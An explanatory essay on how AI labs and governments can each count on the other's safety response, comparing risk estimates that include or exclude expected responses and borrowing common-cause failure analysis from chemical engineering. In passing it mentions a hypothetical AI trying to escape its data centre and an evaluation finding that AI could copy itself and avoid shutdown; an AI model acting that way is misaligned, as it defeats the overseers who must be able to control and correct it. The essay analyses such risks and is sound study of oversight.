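# When AI labs and governments each count on the other to reduce the risk

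## What it means to count a safety response twice

In discussions of AI risk, double counting occurs when two or more actors each take credit for a response they expect from another, so that the total credited exceeds what anyone supplies. A response is any action that would lower the risk, such as a safeguard, a law, a warning or a pause. Credit is the amount by which an actor lowers its estimate of the risk because it expects a response. In the simplest case, an AI company judges its next model tolerable because it expects regulators to step in if the model proves dangerous, the regulators leave the model alone because they assume the company has it under control, and the model is released without either check. This may be rare, or nearly everyone in power may do it habitually, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*,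 an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. How common it is depends partly on what counts as an instance, because several different kinds of inaction look the same from outside.

Labs, governments and outside evaluators can each respond to AI risk. Labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, control those models. Only a lab can retrain its model, isolate it during research or monitor how it behaves inside the company, which are among the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Labs also tend to learn of problems first, and outsiders have little to act on until a lab shares what it has found. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own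 safety policy. Governments can bind every lab at once, including unwilling ones, and can negotiate with other states. Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, divides the work in much the same way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He assigns safeguards and careful training to developers, and looks to the state for legislation and coordination with China. Outside evaluators test or audit models without working for the lab, so they can judge a model without profiting from its release. But they cannot retrain a model or forbid its release, so their warnings lower the risk only if a lab or a government acts on them.

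Double counting can happen only where these powers overlap, as they do in places. If a model has dangerous hacking skills, for example, the lab can hold it back and a government can slow its release. Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The lab and the government could each count on the other to reduce the risk from that model.

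### A worked example

Suppose that such a model is nearly ready, and that releasing it as it stands carries a 20% chance of a disastrous cyberattack. If either the lab or the government responds, the chance falls to 5%, and if both respond, it falls no further. Each thinks the other has an 80% chance of responding. Each will tolerate a risk below 10% and act on anything higher.

The lab works out what risk it would accept by doing nothing:

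0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 4% + 4% = 8%

The lab counts on the government to respond and estimates the risk at 8%. That is under the 10% limit, so the lab goes ahead. The government makes the same calculation, counting on the lab to respond, and also gets 8%, so it leaves the lab alone. Neither has responded, so the risk is still 20%, twice what either was willing to accept.

The 20% is a no-response estimate, the probability of harm if a named response does not happen. The 8% is an all-in estimate, which already includes the responses the estimator expects. Both are reasonable to compute. The gap of 12 percentage points between them is the credit each actor takes for the other's response. The two credits add up to 24 points, but the danger was only 20 points, no response could have cut it by more than 15, and neither actor responded.

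The error is in the 80% estimate. The arithmetic is correct, and a 10% limit may be sensible, but the estimate becomes false when both actors rely on it. If *q* is the chance that the other actor responds, an actor who does nothing faces a risk of 20 − 15*q* percent, which is below 10% when *q* is above two-thirds. An actor who puts *q* at 80% will therefore do nothing, so the other actor was badly wrong to give it an 80% chance of responding. The estimate may still have come from an honest record. For example, the government may have stepped in on four of the last five occasions. But if it wasn't counting on the lab then, that record is a poor guide to what it will do when it is.

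If only one of them had reasoned this way, the reliance would have done no damage. If the lab had counted on the government, for example, and the government had acted regardless, the risk would have fallen to 5% and the lab's assumption would have been correct.

An official comparing notes with the lab should not be reassured that both estimates came out at 8%. They agree because both actors fed the same guess into the same formula, and neither has seen the other do anything. Agreement between two thermometers is some evidence about the temperature because each responds to the air. Combining the forecasts makes the error larger. An onlooker who believes both and treats them as independent will put the chance that at least one actor responds at 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, and the risk at 5.6%. If a third actor can respond as effectively and reasons just like the other two, each of the three counts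 on two others and estimates the risk at 5.6%, while the actual risk is still 20%.

### A four-part test

Real labs and governments seldom attach a probability to each other's behaviour, so a test for the mistake has to work on what they say and do. An actor is making it when four things hold:

1. The actor's judgement of the risk includes a response.
2. The response is someone else's.
3. That other party has not undertaken it, or expects it from the first actor or from a third.
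4. The first actor does less as a result.

A task counts as "undertaken" if the other party is already doing it or has specifically said it will. A general expression of concern about AI does not count.

In the example, the lab and the government each meet all four parts of the test. The test applies to one actor at a time, so a lab could meet it alone by relying on a government that has never considered the matter. That is also a mistake, but the counting is *double* only when a second actor also takes credit for a response it expects from someone else.

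Some parts are easier to check than others. A lab's published risk assessment may well show whether it allows for someone else's response, which covers parts 1 and 2. Checking part 3 means looking at the other party, whose statements may be vague. Part 4 is the hardest to check because it concerns what the actor would otherwise have done, and a lab has little reason to publish a list of the safeguards it decided to skip. If a chief executive says that regulation will take care of the risk, that is evidence for parts 1 and 2 but perhaps not for part 4.

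### What it is easy to confuse with double counting

Free riding means leaving a task to others because one benefits no matter who does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning. If others are producing some good, a member of the group will enjoy it without contributing. If they are not, that member's contribution will not be enough to produce it. In both cases the member is better off not contributing. This reasoning requires no false belief, yet if everyone follows it, nobody produces the good. An observer then sees the same neglected task that double counting would leave behind.

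One way to distinguish double counting from free riding is to ask what the actor would do if it learned the other's actual plans. When the lab in the worked example learns that the government plans nothing, it sees that it faces a 20% risk against a 10% limit, and so it responds. A free rider would not change its behaviour, because it already knew or did not care. The encyclopedia draws a related distinction between problems caused by conflicting interests and problems caused by missing information, as when two people agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Pure double counting is a problem of missing information, since both actors would rather respond than live with a 20% risk, and each is wrong about the other. David Hume thought that two neighbours could manage to drain a meadow they shared because "'tis easy for them to know each other's mind", while a thousand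 could not. A lab and a government are also only two parties and can ask each other, which is some reason to think they can correct the mistake.

A hard case is a lab that uses safety research paid for by a rival, correctly expects the rival to keep paying, and spends nothing of its own. The lab relies on someone else's response and does less because of it. But the rival is doing the research, so part 3 fails and this is free riding. Mixed cases must be common, since a lab that would rather not pay has a motive to find the 80% plausible. Accurate beliefs also don't guarantee that anyone acts. The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough for everyone, but each player prefers that someone else make it. Even fully informed players can leave the job undone.

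The lab in the example wrongly thought it had an agreed division of labour. Suppose a lab does have one, and drops its own test of whether a model helps with biological weapons because a government institute has agreed in writing to run that test before release. The lab's judgement of the risk includes someone else's response, and the lab does less. But part 3 does not hold, because the institute has taken on the job. If the institute then neglects the test, the fault is a broken promise. If the letter instead said that the institute would review whatever results the lab sends it, each would be waiting for the other to run the test, and all four parts would hold despite the signed document.

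The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is a real agreement near this boundary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page voluntary pact on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A government that leaves auditing to the companies is therefore relying on a task they have accepted, with a deadline. Part 3 fails because the companies have made a promise, though it may be a weak one (President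 Trump described the pact as "morally binding").

The division of responsibility is less clear beyond auditing. The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". If Sacks meant that the government need do nothing more, and Amodei was counting on the government to do the rest, then nobody has taken on the rest. These remarks are too brief to show what either man was assuming, let alone whether he did less because of it.

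An optimist who thinks that the model in the example carries a 2% risk even if nobody acts may be badly wrong, but isn't counting on anyone else's response, so part 1 fails. Optimists who do expect others to act are harder to classify. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett argues that substantial AI regulation will probably come about by default. Barnett adds that this is no reason to "sit back and relax", and urges effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) to work on making the regulation thoughtful and well targeted instead of on making sure that it happens. This advice doesn't reduce total effort, so on a natural reading part 4 fails. But it does reduce effort on one task, pressing for any regulation at all, because Barnett expects governments to regulate anyway. If legislators were waiting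 for that pressure, the advice would come close to the mistake on that task. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to specify the response precisely first.

A lab may also fail to act because it believes nobody else will. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among leading AI developers that progress might soon demand a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A month earlier, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had similarly argued that a pause by one lab would do little except change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify one another. A lab that reasons this way doesn't lower its estimate of the risk in the expectation that its rivals will pause.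 It does nothing about the full 20% because it thinks that acting alone would barely change that figure. Firm evidence that the others were about to stop would give this lab a reason to stop as well, whereas the lab in the worked example would take the same evidence as permission to carry on.

The hard case at this boundary is an appeal for help. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. By asking, they acknowledged that the tools did not exist yet, and signatories who continue to treat them as missing are not counting on them. The case is hard because the signatories were still looking to the government for something that no lab can supply alone, which sounds like part 2. A lab would make the mistake if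 it approved its next training run partly because it expected the government to be able to slow things down later, even though the government had not agreed to build anything.

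## Risk estimates that already include the expected response

A published figure for the risk from AI may be an all-in estimate, a no-response estimate or something in between, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. With only one possible response, the formula connecting the two is:

P(harm) = P(response) × P(harm | response) + P(no response) × P(harm | no response)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the all-in estimate, and P(harm | no response) is the no-response estimate. With several possible responses the formula becomes P(harm) = Σ P(response) × P(harm | response), with one term for each thing people might do, including nothing. The credit, the gap between the two estimates, is then:

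credit = P(response) × [P(harm | no response) − P(harm | response)]

A forecaster can give the expected response too much credit by overestimating either how likely anyone is to respond or how much the response would help.

Forecasters with very different beliefs can publish the same all-in estimate, and a minister who saw only the published figures would think they agreed. Suppose three forecasters each publish a figure of 12.5%. The first thinks no response would make any difference. The second sees a 50% chance of a response that would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. The third thinks disaster is 80% likely if nobody responds, but is 90% sure somebody will, which would bring the risk down to 5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%). If nobody then responds, the first forecaster still puts the risk at 12.5%, but the second puts it at 20% and the third at 80%.

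### The conditions behind Ord's and Shah's figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the next century at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that roughly ten of those seventeen percentage points come from unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. Ord wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", so his one in ten for AI already allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk. His estimate without those efforts would presumably be higher.

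Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also put the risk at one in ten, but with a different condition. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists are people who give great weight to humanity's distant future, and many of them work on AI safety. With their efforts included, Shah later guessed that the risk was 5%. He called both numbers made up, the second even more so. He later thought he should perhaps raise the two risk estimates to about 15% and 9%, because he was pessimistic about worlds in which AI improves in a sudden jump.

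Ord's and Shah's figures are both one in ten only by coincidence. Ord's includes everybody's response to the risk, while Shah's leaves out one group's. Ord also counts catastrophes short of extinction as well as extinction itself, and Shah was considering only extinction caused by AI systems that pursue goals other than ours.

Shah's one in ten leaves out the longtermists' response but includes the labs'. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to properly fix the problems they found. He also told AI Impacts that institutions developing AI would probably be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A longtermist choosing a career can compare one in ten with one in twenty to get some idea of how much the movement's work helps. But a lab that took one in ten as permission to be less careful would undermine one of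 the reasons Shah gave for the figure.

Shah reports that Ord doesn't attach a condition because it's usually unclear what exactly one is conditioning on. This is a fair complaint. When a participant in one online discussion of these estimates gave a 50% chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination", another immediately asked whether that covered all risks or only AI, whether it ran until the first human-level AI or until the end of the universe, and whether "fine" meant survival or something close to the best possible future. It's also hard to imagine a world where nobody responds to anything, since even a reckless company fixes a product that doesn't work. Specifying which response the estimate excludes removes much of the difficulty. Shah says that Ord liked the phrase "without action from longtermists", which at least makes clear whose work to subtract.

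### Do forecasters underrate people's efforts?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that predictions of disaster tend to take too little account of how people will respond, a tendency he called "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and others predicted disaster from the Y2K bug, which threatened to crash computers at the start of the year 2000. Schubert thought most such cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it. He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and people often fail to distinguish predictions from warnings. A prediction is an all-in estimate, the outcome the speaker would bet on, while a warning is a no-response estimate of what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. Anyone who mistakes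 a warning for a prediction will later conclude that the speaker was too gloomy.

Matthew Barnett applies the same idea to AI in his case for expecting regulation by default. He objects to what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity in many stories about AI risk. In one of them, an AI tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had already objected that people would react far more strongly to a new and poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year. Barnett argues that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI will improve visibly over years rather than all at once, and that people naturally care about not being killed. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.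 These might include testing a model in a simulation or using a second model as a lie detector.

Readers of Schubert's argument replied with examples of disasters that people foresaw but failed to prevent, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. They also disputed some of the apparent successes. The world has avoided nuclear war so far, but there were several near misses and the Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone, so it's hard to say that people foresaw the danger and averted it. There is also a selection effect, because only survivors can look back and judge that past dangers weren't so bad.

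A response can also happen and do little good. Barnett accepts this and gives the example of a 1998 US copyright law that banned people from bypassing copy protection even when they weren't infringing copyright. Some critics argue that it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure. If AI regulation turned out like that, P(response) would be close to 100%, but P(harm | response) would be barely lower than P(harm | no response), so expecting a response would justify almost no reduction in the risk estimate. A response can also be withdrawn. Barnett's first example of society taking AI seriously was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2035, but a risk estimate lowered in 2023 because of the order would have needed revising.

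Schubert claimed only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He thought people were more likely to sleepwalk when they couldn't see a danger in time or couldn't act on it once they had. Barnett and Shah both rely on AI improving gradually, so their optimism depends heavily on people seeing the danger in time. Measuring how common the bias is would require a representative sample of past warnings. Even that might not settle the question, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell a successful response from a false alarm. For example, Schubert counts Y2K as a disaster that people averted, while an AI sceptic in a 2023 forecasting study cited it as a case of theorists scaring themselves.

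### When a forecast changes the response

Schubert also noticed that predictions of disaster can be self-defeating. Everyone knows that people will respond to a serious danger, so a warning about what would happen if they did nothing is easy to dismiss. A prediction of disaster that already accounts for their response is more alarming, and so may prompt the extra effort that makes it false. He added that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating in the same way.

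A forecaster who knows this can try to allow for it. Suppose that the danger is 20% if nobody responds and that a response removes three quarters of it, leaving 5%. Suppose also that people respond to what they read: if the published risk is *r*, a response comes with probability 4*r*. Publishing 10%, for example, brings a response with probability 40%. The actual risk is then the original 20% less the 15 points that a response would remove, multiplied by the chance of a response:

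actual risk = 0.2 − 0.15 × 4*r* = 0.2 − 0.6*r*

For the forecast to come true, the published risk has to equal the actual risk:

*r* = 0.2 − 0.6*r*, so 1.6*r* = 0.2 and *r* = 12.5%

At 12.5% the chance of a response is 50%, and an even chance of 5% or 20% does average 12.5%. Any other published figure makes itself wrong:

| Published risk | Chance of a response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8% |
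| 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 32% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% |

A forecaster who publishes the no-response estimate of 20% will look like an alarmist, because the response to it lowers the risk to 8%. If the published estimate is a reassuring 5%, the actual risk will be 17%. If the forecaster keeps replacing the published figure with the resulting risk, the figures run 20%, 8%, 15.2%, 10.9%, 13.5% and so on, converging on 12.5%.

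The successive forecasts converge only because the public in this example reacts fairly mildly. If people reacted twice as strongly, responding with probability 8*r* (up to a maximum of 1), the self-consistent forecast would be about 9.1%, but a forecaster correcting the figure step by step might never reach it. Publishing 5% would produce an actual risk of 14%, publishing 14% would make a response certain and bring the risk back to 5%, and the forecasts would keep alternating between the two.

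Suppose the forecaster publishes 12.5%, and the readers, who tolerate any risk up to 15%, decide to do nothing. The response that the forecaster counted on doesn't come, so the actual risk is 20%. The forecaster's arithmetic was correct, but the assumption about the readers was wrong. Knowing about the 15% limit in advance wouldn't help. If these readers respond exactly when the published figure is above 15%, then publishing any figure up to 15% leads to a risk of 20%, and publishing any higher figure leads to a risk of 5%, so no single figure can match the risk that results. The two conditional figures, 20% without a response and 5% with one, stay correct whatever the readers do, because neither includes a guess about them.

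Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described a similar feedback in June 2025. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he argued that if p(doom), the probability that AI ends or ruins human civilisation, is really high, all of humanity will at some point be "aligned in making sure that's not the case". He called this "self-modulating" and said it made him optimistic. His next remark, about the underlying risk, is garbled in the transcript. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) interprets it as acknowledging that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". This is probably right, since he immediately added that he nevertheless had a lot of faith in humanity rising to meet the moment. If so, Pichai's estimate of the risk is high without a response and lower with the response he expects, and he was open about the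 gap.

This is a plausible description of how people react to danger, and it's the same assumption as the 4*r* in the example. But this feedback only reduces the risk, and in the example 12.5% remains. It also depends on people being alarmed. If listeners remember the optimism and forget the high underlying risk, they have less reason to respond in the way the optimism assumes. They also have to notice the danger while they can still act, and the phrase "at some point" doesn't specify that they will.

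Pichai also didn't say who would do what. "All of humanity" includes Google, which develops some of the most capable models, so his remark doesn't clearly rely on others to respond. Nothing in it suggests that Google does less about safety as a result. Under the four-part test, Pichai's estimate includes an expected response, but his remark isn't enough to show that he made the mistake.

### What forecasters assumed in 2023

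The best evidence on how much forecasters count on the expected response comes from a small study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks each joined a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's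 views. The participants were looking for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because of policy responses, not because of anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react.

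One of these three explained that they went from 60% to 30% partly because a shift in public opinion had made coordination or a slowdown of AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. Both seem to have been making all-in estimates from the start and to have raised P(response). The third, who went from 21% to 18%, had thought harder about regulation and now found it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. This participant admitted that the original model hadn't really included regulation. So the 21% was close to a no-response estimate as far as regulation was concerned, but it went into the same group median as all-in estimates that other people had given in answer to the same question.

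Rosenberg and colleagues list the adequacy of society's response as one of four main sources of long-term disagreement. The others are how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics often expected a response without saying whose. One wrote that humans would put up "sufficient guardrails" and compared humanity to an immune system. But another expected governments to regulate, and had become more confident of it since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third expected testers and hackers, including hostile ones working for foreign states, to probe any critical system severely. A fourth pointed to armies, intelligence agencies and companies that would all want to survive. The sceptics gave a median 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, because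 of coordinated human decisions, cost or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The concerned participants doubted both labs and governments. One called the leading labs reckless and said they were failing to take straightforward precautions. Another argued that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that efforts against nuclear proliferation and climate change had fallen well short despite widespread alarm.

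One sceptic, under the alias James, came close to describing double counting in what he called a "warning paradox". His own forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried researchers would work hard on the problem. He suggested that their forecasts might be high partly because his was low. He thought it was "perhaps unwise" to be more confident of the researchers' success than they were. James was not yet double counting, because the researchers really were doing the work and he wasn't doing less of anything. But if a funder cut the researchers' budget because of his low forecast, the cut would remove part of the reason the forecast was low.

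The study also asked for the risk given certain events. These are the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether each event happens by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 18% | 27.8% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
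| Intergovernmental AI safety body including the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The "if not" columns can't safely be read as no-response estimates, for two reasons. The researchers calculated those numbers from each participant's other answers instead of asking for them directly. More seriously, "given that regulation passes" can mean the effect of regulation with everything else held fixed, or the risk in the kind of world where regulation passes. Only the first meaning is useful for deciding whether to regulate, but Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants used the second. A government may regulate because AI has become frightening, so the fact that it has regulated is partly evidence of greater danger. If participants reasoned this way, the gap between 27.8% and 18% would understate how much the concerned group thought regulation would help.

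Participants had the same problem with a question about an evaluator finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant said such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know what the overall effect would be. In the formula, the finding raises both P(response) and P(harm | no response), so the all-in estimate could move either way.

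Even so, the table shows that regulation can explain only part of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics thought regulation more likely than the concerned group did (their medians were 50% and 36%), but their median risk estimate without regulation was still only 0.14%, while the concerned group's with regulation was 18%. The estimates would have differed by a factor of more than a hundred even if the groups had agreed completely about regulation. Other expected responses could matter more, because the sceptics were also counting on hackers, armies and engineers, and nobody asked them to estimate the risk without any of these.

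Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 that put numbers on both kinds of estimate are hard to find. In December 2025 Shah, by then leading a safety team at Google DeepMind, did distinguish between two kinds of response, though he gave no probabilities for either. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, technical safety research would largely keep pace, because it's very similar to the work that makes models more capable. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills, and he doubted that society would be willing to use AI to accelerate it. A single figure for "society's response" would therefore average technical safety research, which Shah expects to largely keep up, with governance, which he fears won't.

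### Using an all-in estimate to decide

An actor who relaxes after reading a risk estimate that already includes the expected response is reasoning roughly like this: "The risk is 12.5%. I can accept anything up to 15%. Therefore I don't need to respond."

The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises without a third, that the risk will still be 12.5% if this actor does nothing. The first premise may be true, since a forecaster who assigned 12.5% in many situations like this one would be well calibrated if harm followed in one out of eight. The second is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, and we can grant it for the sake of argument.

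How an actor should interpret a risk estimate depends on whose response the forecaster included. Suppose the forecaster estimated the risk at 12.5% by assuming a 50% chance that this actor would respond, with a risk of 5% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The actor is then choosing between 5% and 20%, and the 12.5% estimate applies only until it chooses. It's as if a hospital gave a patient a 95% chance of survival because it expected the surgeon to operate, and the surgeon cancelled the operation because of that estimate.

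If the forecaster was counting on somebody else, the third premise would hold if that party was going to respond whatever this actor did. Leaving the job to them could then be sensible. An actor therefore needs an estimate that includes everyone else's expected response but not its own. Shah's one in ten is such an estimate for longtermists. Barnett needs one too, because he wants to know which problems would remain if effective altruists did nothing more about them. But an actor that leaves out its own response can still misjudge what others will do, as did the lab and the government that each arrived at 8%.

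The all-in estimate is the right one for people who can't do much about the risk from AI, such as an insurer setting a premium or a family deciding how much to save. They want to know how likely harm is after everyone has responded. A defender of all-in estimates might add that most actors are in this position, since one more response among thousands barely changes the total. That is reasonable for a single voter, but much less so for a lab deciding whether to release its own model or for the US government, because a large part of the expected response may be theirs.

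A more sweeping objection is that nobody should base policy on such numbers at all, and Rosenberg and colleagues themselves report a good deal of evidence for it. They know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades, and most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years or less. The concerned participants spent about ten minutes estimating the risk of catastrophe if two incidents occurred in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people, and their median forecast was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also misjudged their own reactions. Many of the concerned group expected new policies to change their forecasts very little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks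 because of policy news.

This evidence is a good reason not to base a decision on the difference between 12.5% and 15%, and not to treat the five points between Shah's two figures as a measurement of what longtermists achieve. It is a weaker reason to ignore the distinction between the two kinds of estimate. An official who refuses to use probabilities and says only that the risk looks manageable is still assuming that somebody will manage it, and a colleague can still ask who. In the formula, the all-in estimate combines the no-response estimate with two more uncertain quantities, the chance of a response and the risk that would remain after it. Somebody who distrusts the forecasts should therefore be at least as suspicious of a reassuring all-in estimate as of a no-response estimate.

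Some decisions may not need a precise figure. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

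## Counting one safeguard in two assessments

A minister who reads a lab's risk assessment alongside the government's own can count the same safeguard twice, even when both documents are accurate. Chemical engineers have a similar problem when an alarm, an automatic valve and a trained operator all guard against the same spill, because each safeguard can tempt them to worry less about the other two. Many engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Several companies had developed versions of it by 1997, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on the method, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001.

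### When a protective layer earns credit

The analyst takes one chain of events at a time, such as a pump that fails to stop and a tank that overflows. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the triggering event by the probability that each protective layer fails, then compares the result with the risk the company will tolerate. A layer is included only if it meets the definition in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA*. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed, and auditable, so that somebody can check it. It must also be independent of the triggering event and of the components of every other layer.

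Suppose the tank has an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve that both read from the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks, neither works, so the analyst can't give full credit to both. If the stuck sensor also caused the tank to overfill, the analyst can't give credit to either. Primatech, a safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another, and that mistakes in deciding which ones qualify are common.

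By this standard, the lab that counted on an 80% chance of government action should not have lowered its risk estimate at all on that basis, because nobody can audit a response that hasn't been undertaken. The rule is deliberately strict, so the estimate will often be too high. That matters little to an engineer deciding whether to fit another valve, since too much caution only results in an extra valve.

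### The same credit in two reports

Suppose that the risk from a new model is 20% with no safeguards. The lab's safeguards halve it, and government monitoring then cuts what remains to a quarter:

20% × 1/2 × 1/4 = 2.5%

The lab publishes a report which takes both safeguards into account and concludes that they reduce the risk by a factor of eight. The government publishes its own report, takes the same two safeguards into account and also finds a factor of eight. Both are right. But a reader who takes these for two separate reductions will multiply them:

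20% × 1/8 × 1/8 = 0.31%

This reader has counted both the lab's safeguards and the monitoring twice, and so believes the risk is an eighth of its actual size. Listing the safeguards by name would reveal the mistake, because the same two would appear in both reports, but stating only that "existing measures reduce the risk by 87.5%" would hide it.

Listing the safeguards doesn't help if one depends on the other. Suppose the monitoring consists only of officials reading the lab's report. The dangers that get past the lab's safeguards are mostly ones the lab missed, so they aren't in the report and the officials miss them too. The monitoring then removes none of the risk, which stays at 10%. That is four times the correct figure for independent monitoring and 32 times what the careless reader believes.

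Real monitoring will usually fall in between. If the officials investigate in half of all cases and rely on the lab's word in the other half, the risk is 10% × (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 6.25%. Reading a report also helps when the lab has found a problem and declined to fix it, since an official can then insist on a fix. So it is useful to know how often a monitor could find a problem that the lab hadn't found.

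A reader can make the multiplication error with documents from one company by counting a safeguard that appears in two of them as two safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models covered by the EU's AI Act, overlaps in some areas with the company's older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI acknowledges the overlap and says that the two together describe its practices.

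### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying two safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent, meaning that learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one safeguard failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. In one example, two pressure sensors both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged their shared connection, or because someone has calibrated both wrongly. Coupling factors are usually things the safeguards have in common, such as their design, software, maintenance staff or procedures.

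The beta-factor model puts a number on this. It divides each safeguard's failures into a share β that comes from a common cause and disables every safeguard at once, and a share 1 − β that is the safeguard's own. If each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent (β = 0), they fail together 1% of the time. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures are shared (β = 0.2), shared failures disable both 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the time. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.64% of the time, so both fail about 2.6% of the time in total.

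Most of that 2.6% comes from the shared cause, so adding another safeguard of the same kind does little. A third safeguard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% if all three were independent. With a fifth of failures shared, it would cut the risk only from 2.6% to 2.05%, and adding more safeguards of this kind could never bring it below 2%. Finding and removing the shared cause would be better.

Engineers have tended to set β too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or shared. The standard Norwegian data handbook listed β as 5% to 7% for the main types of equipment, but the field data suggested 11% to 20%, with fire dampers the worst. For two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, raising β from 5% to 15%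 raises the chance of a joint failure from 1.4% to 2.2%. The results varied widely between sites, and some recorded no shared failures for certain equipment, so figures from a gas platform shouldn't be applied to an AI lab. The tendency to set β too low does carry over, however. Engineers had inspected and tested these physical devices for years, in an industry whose Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence", and the usual estimates were still too optimistic.

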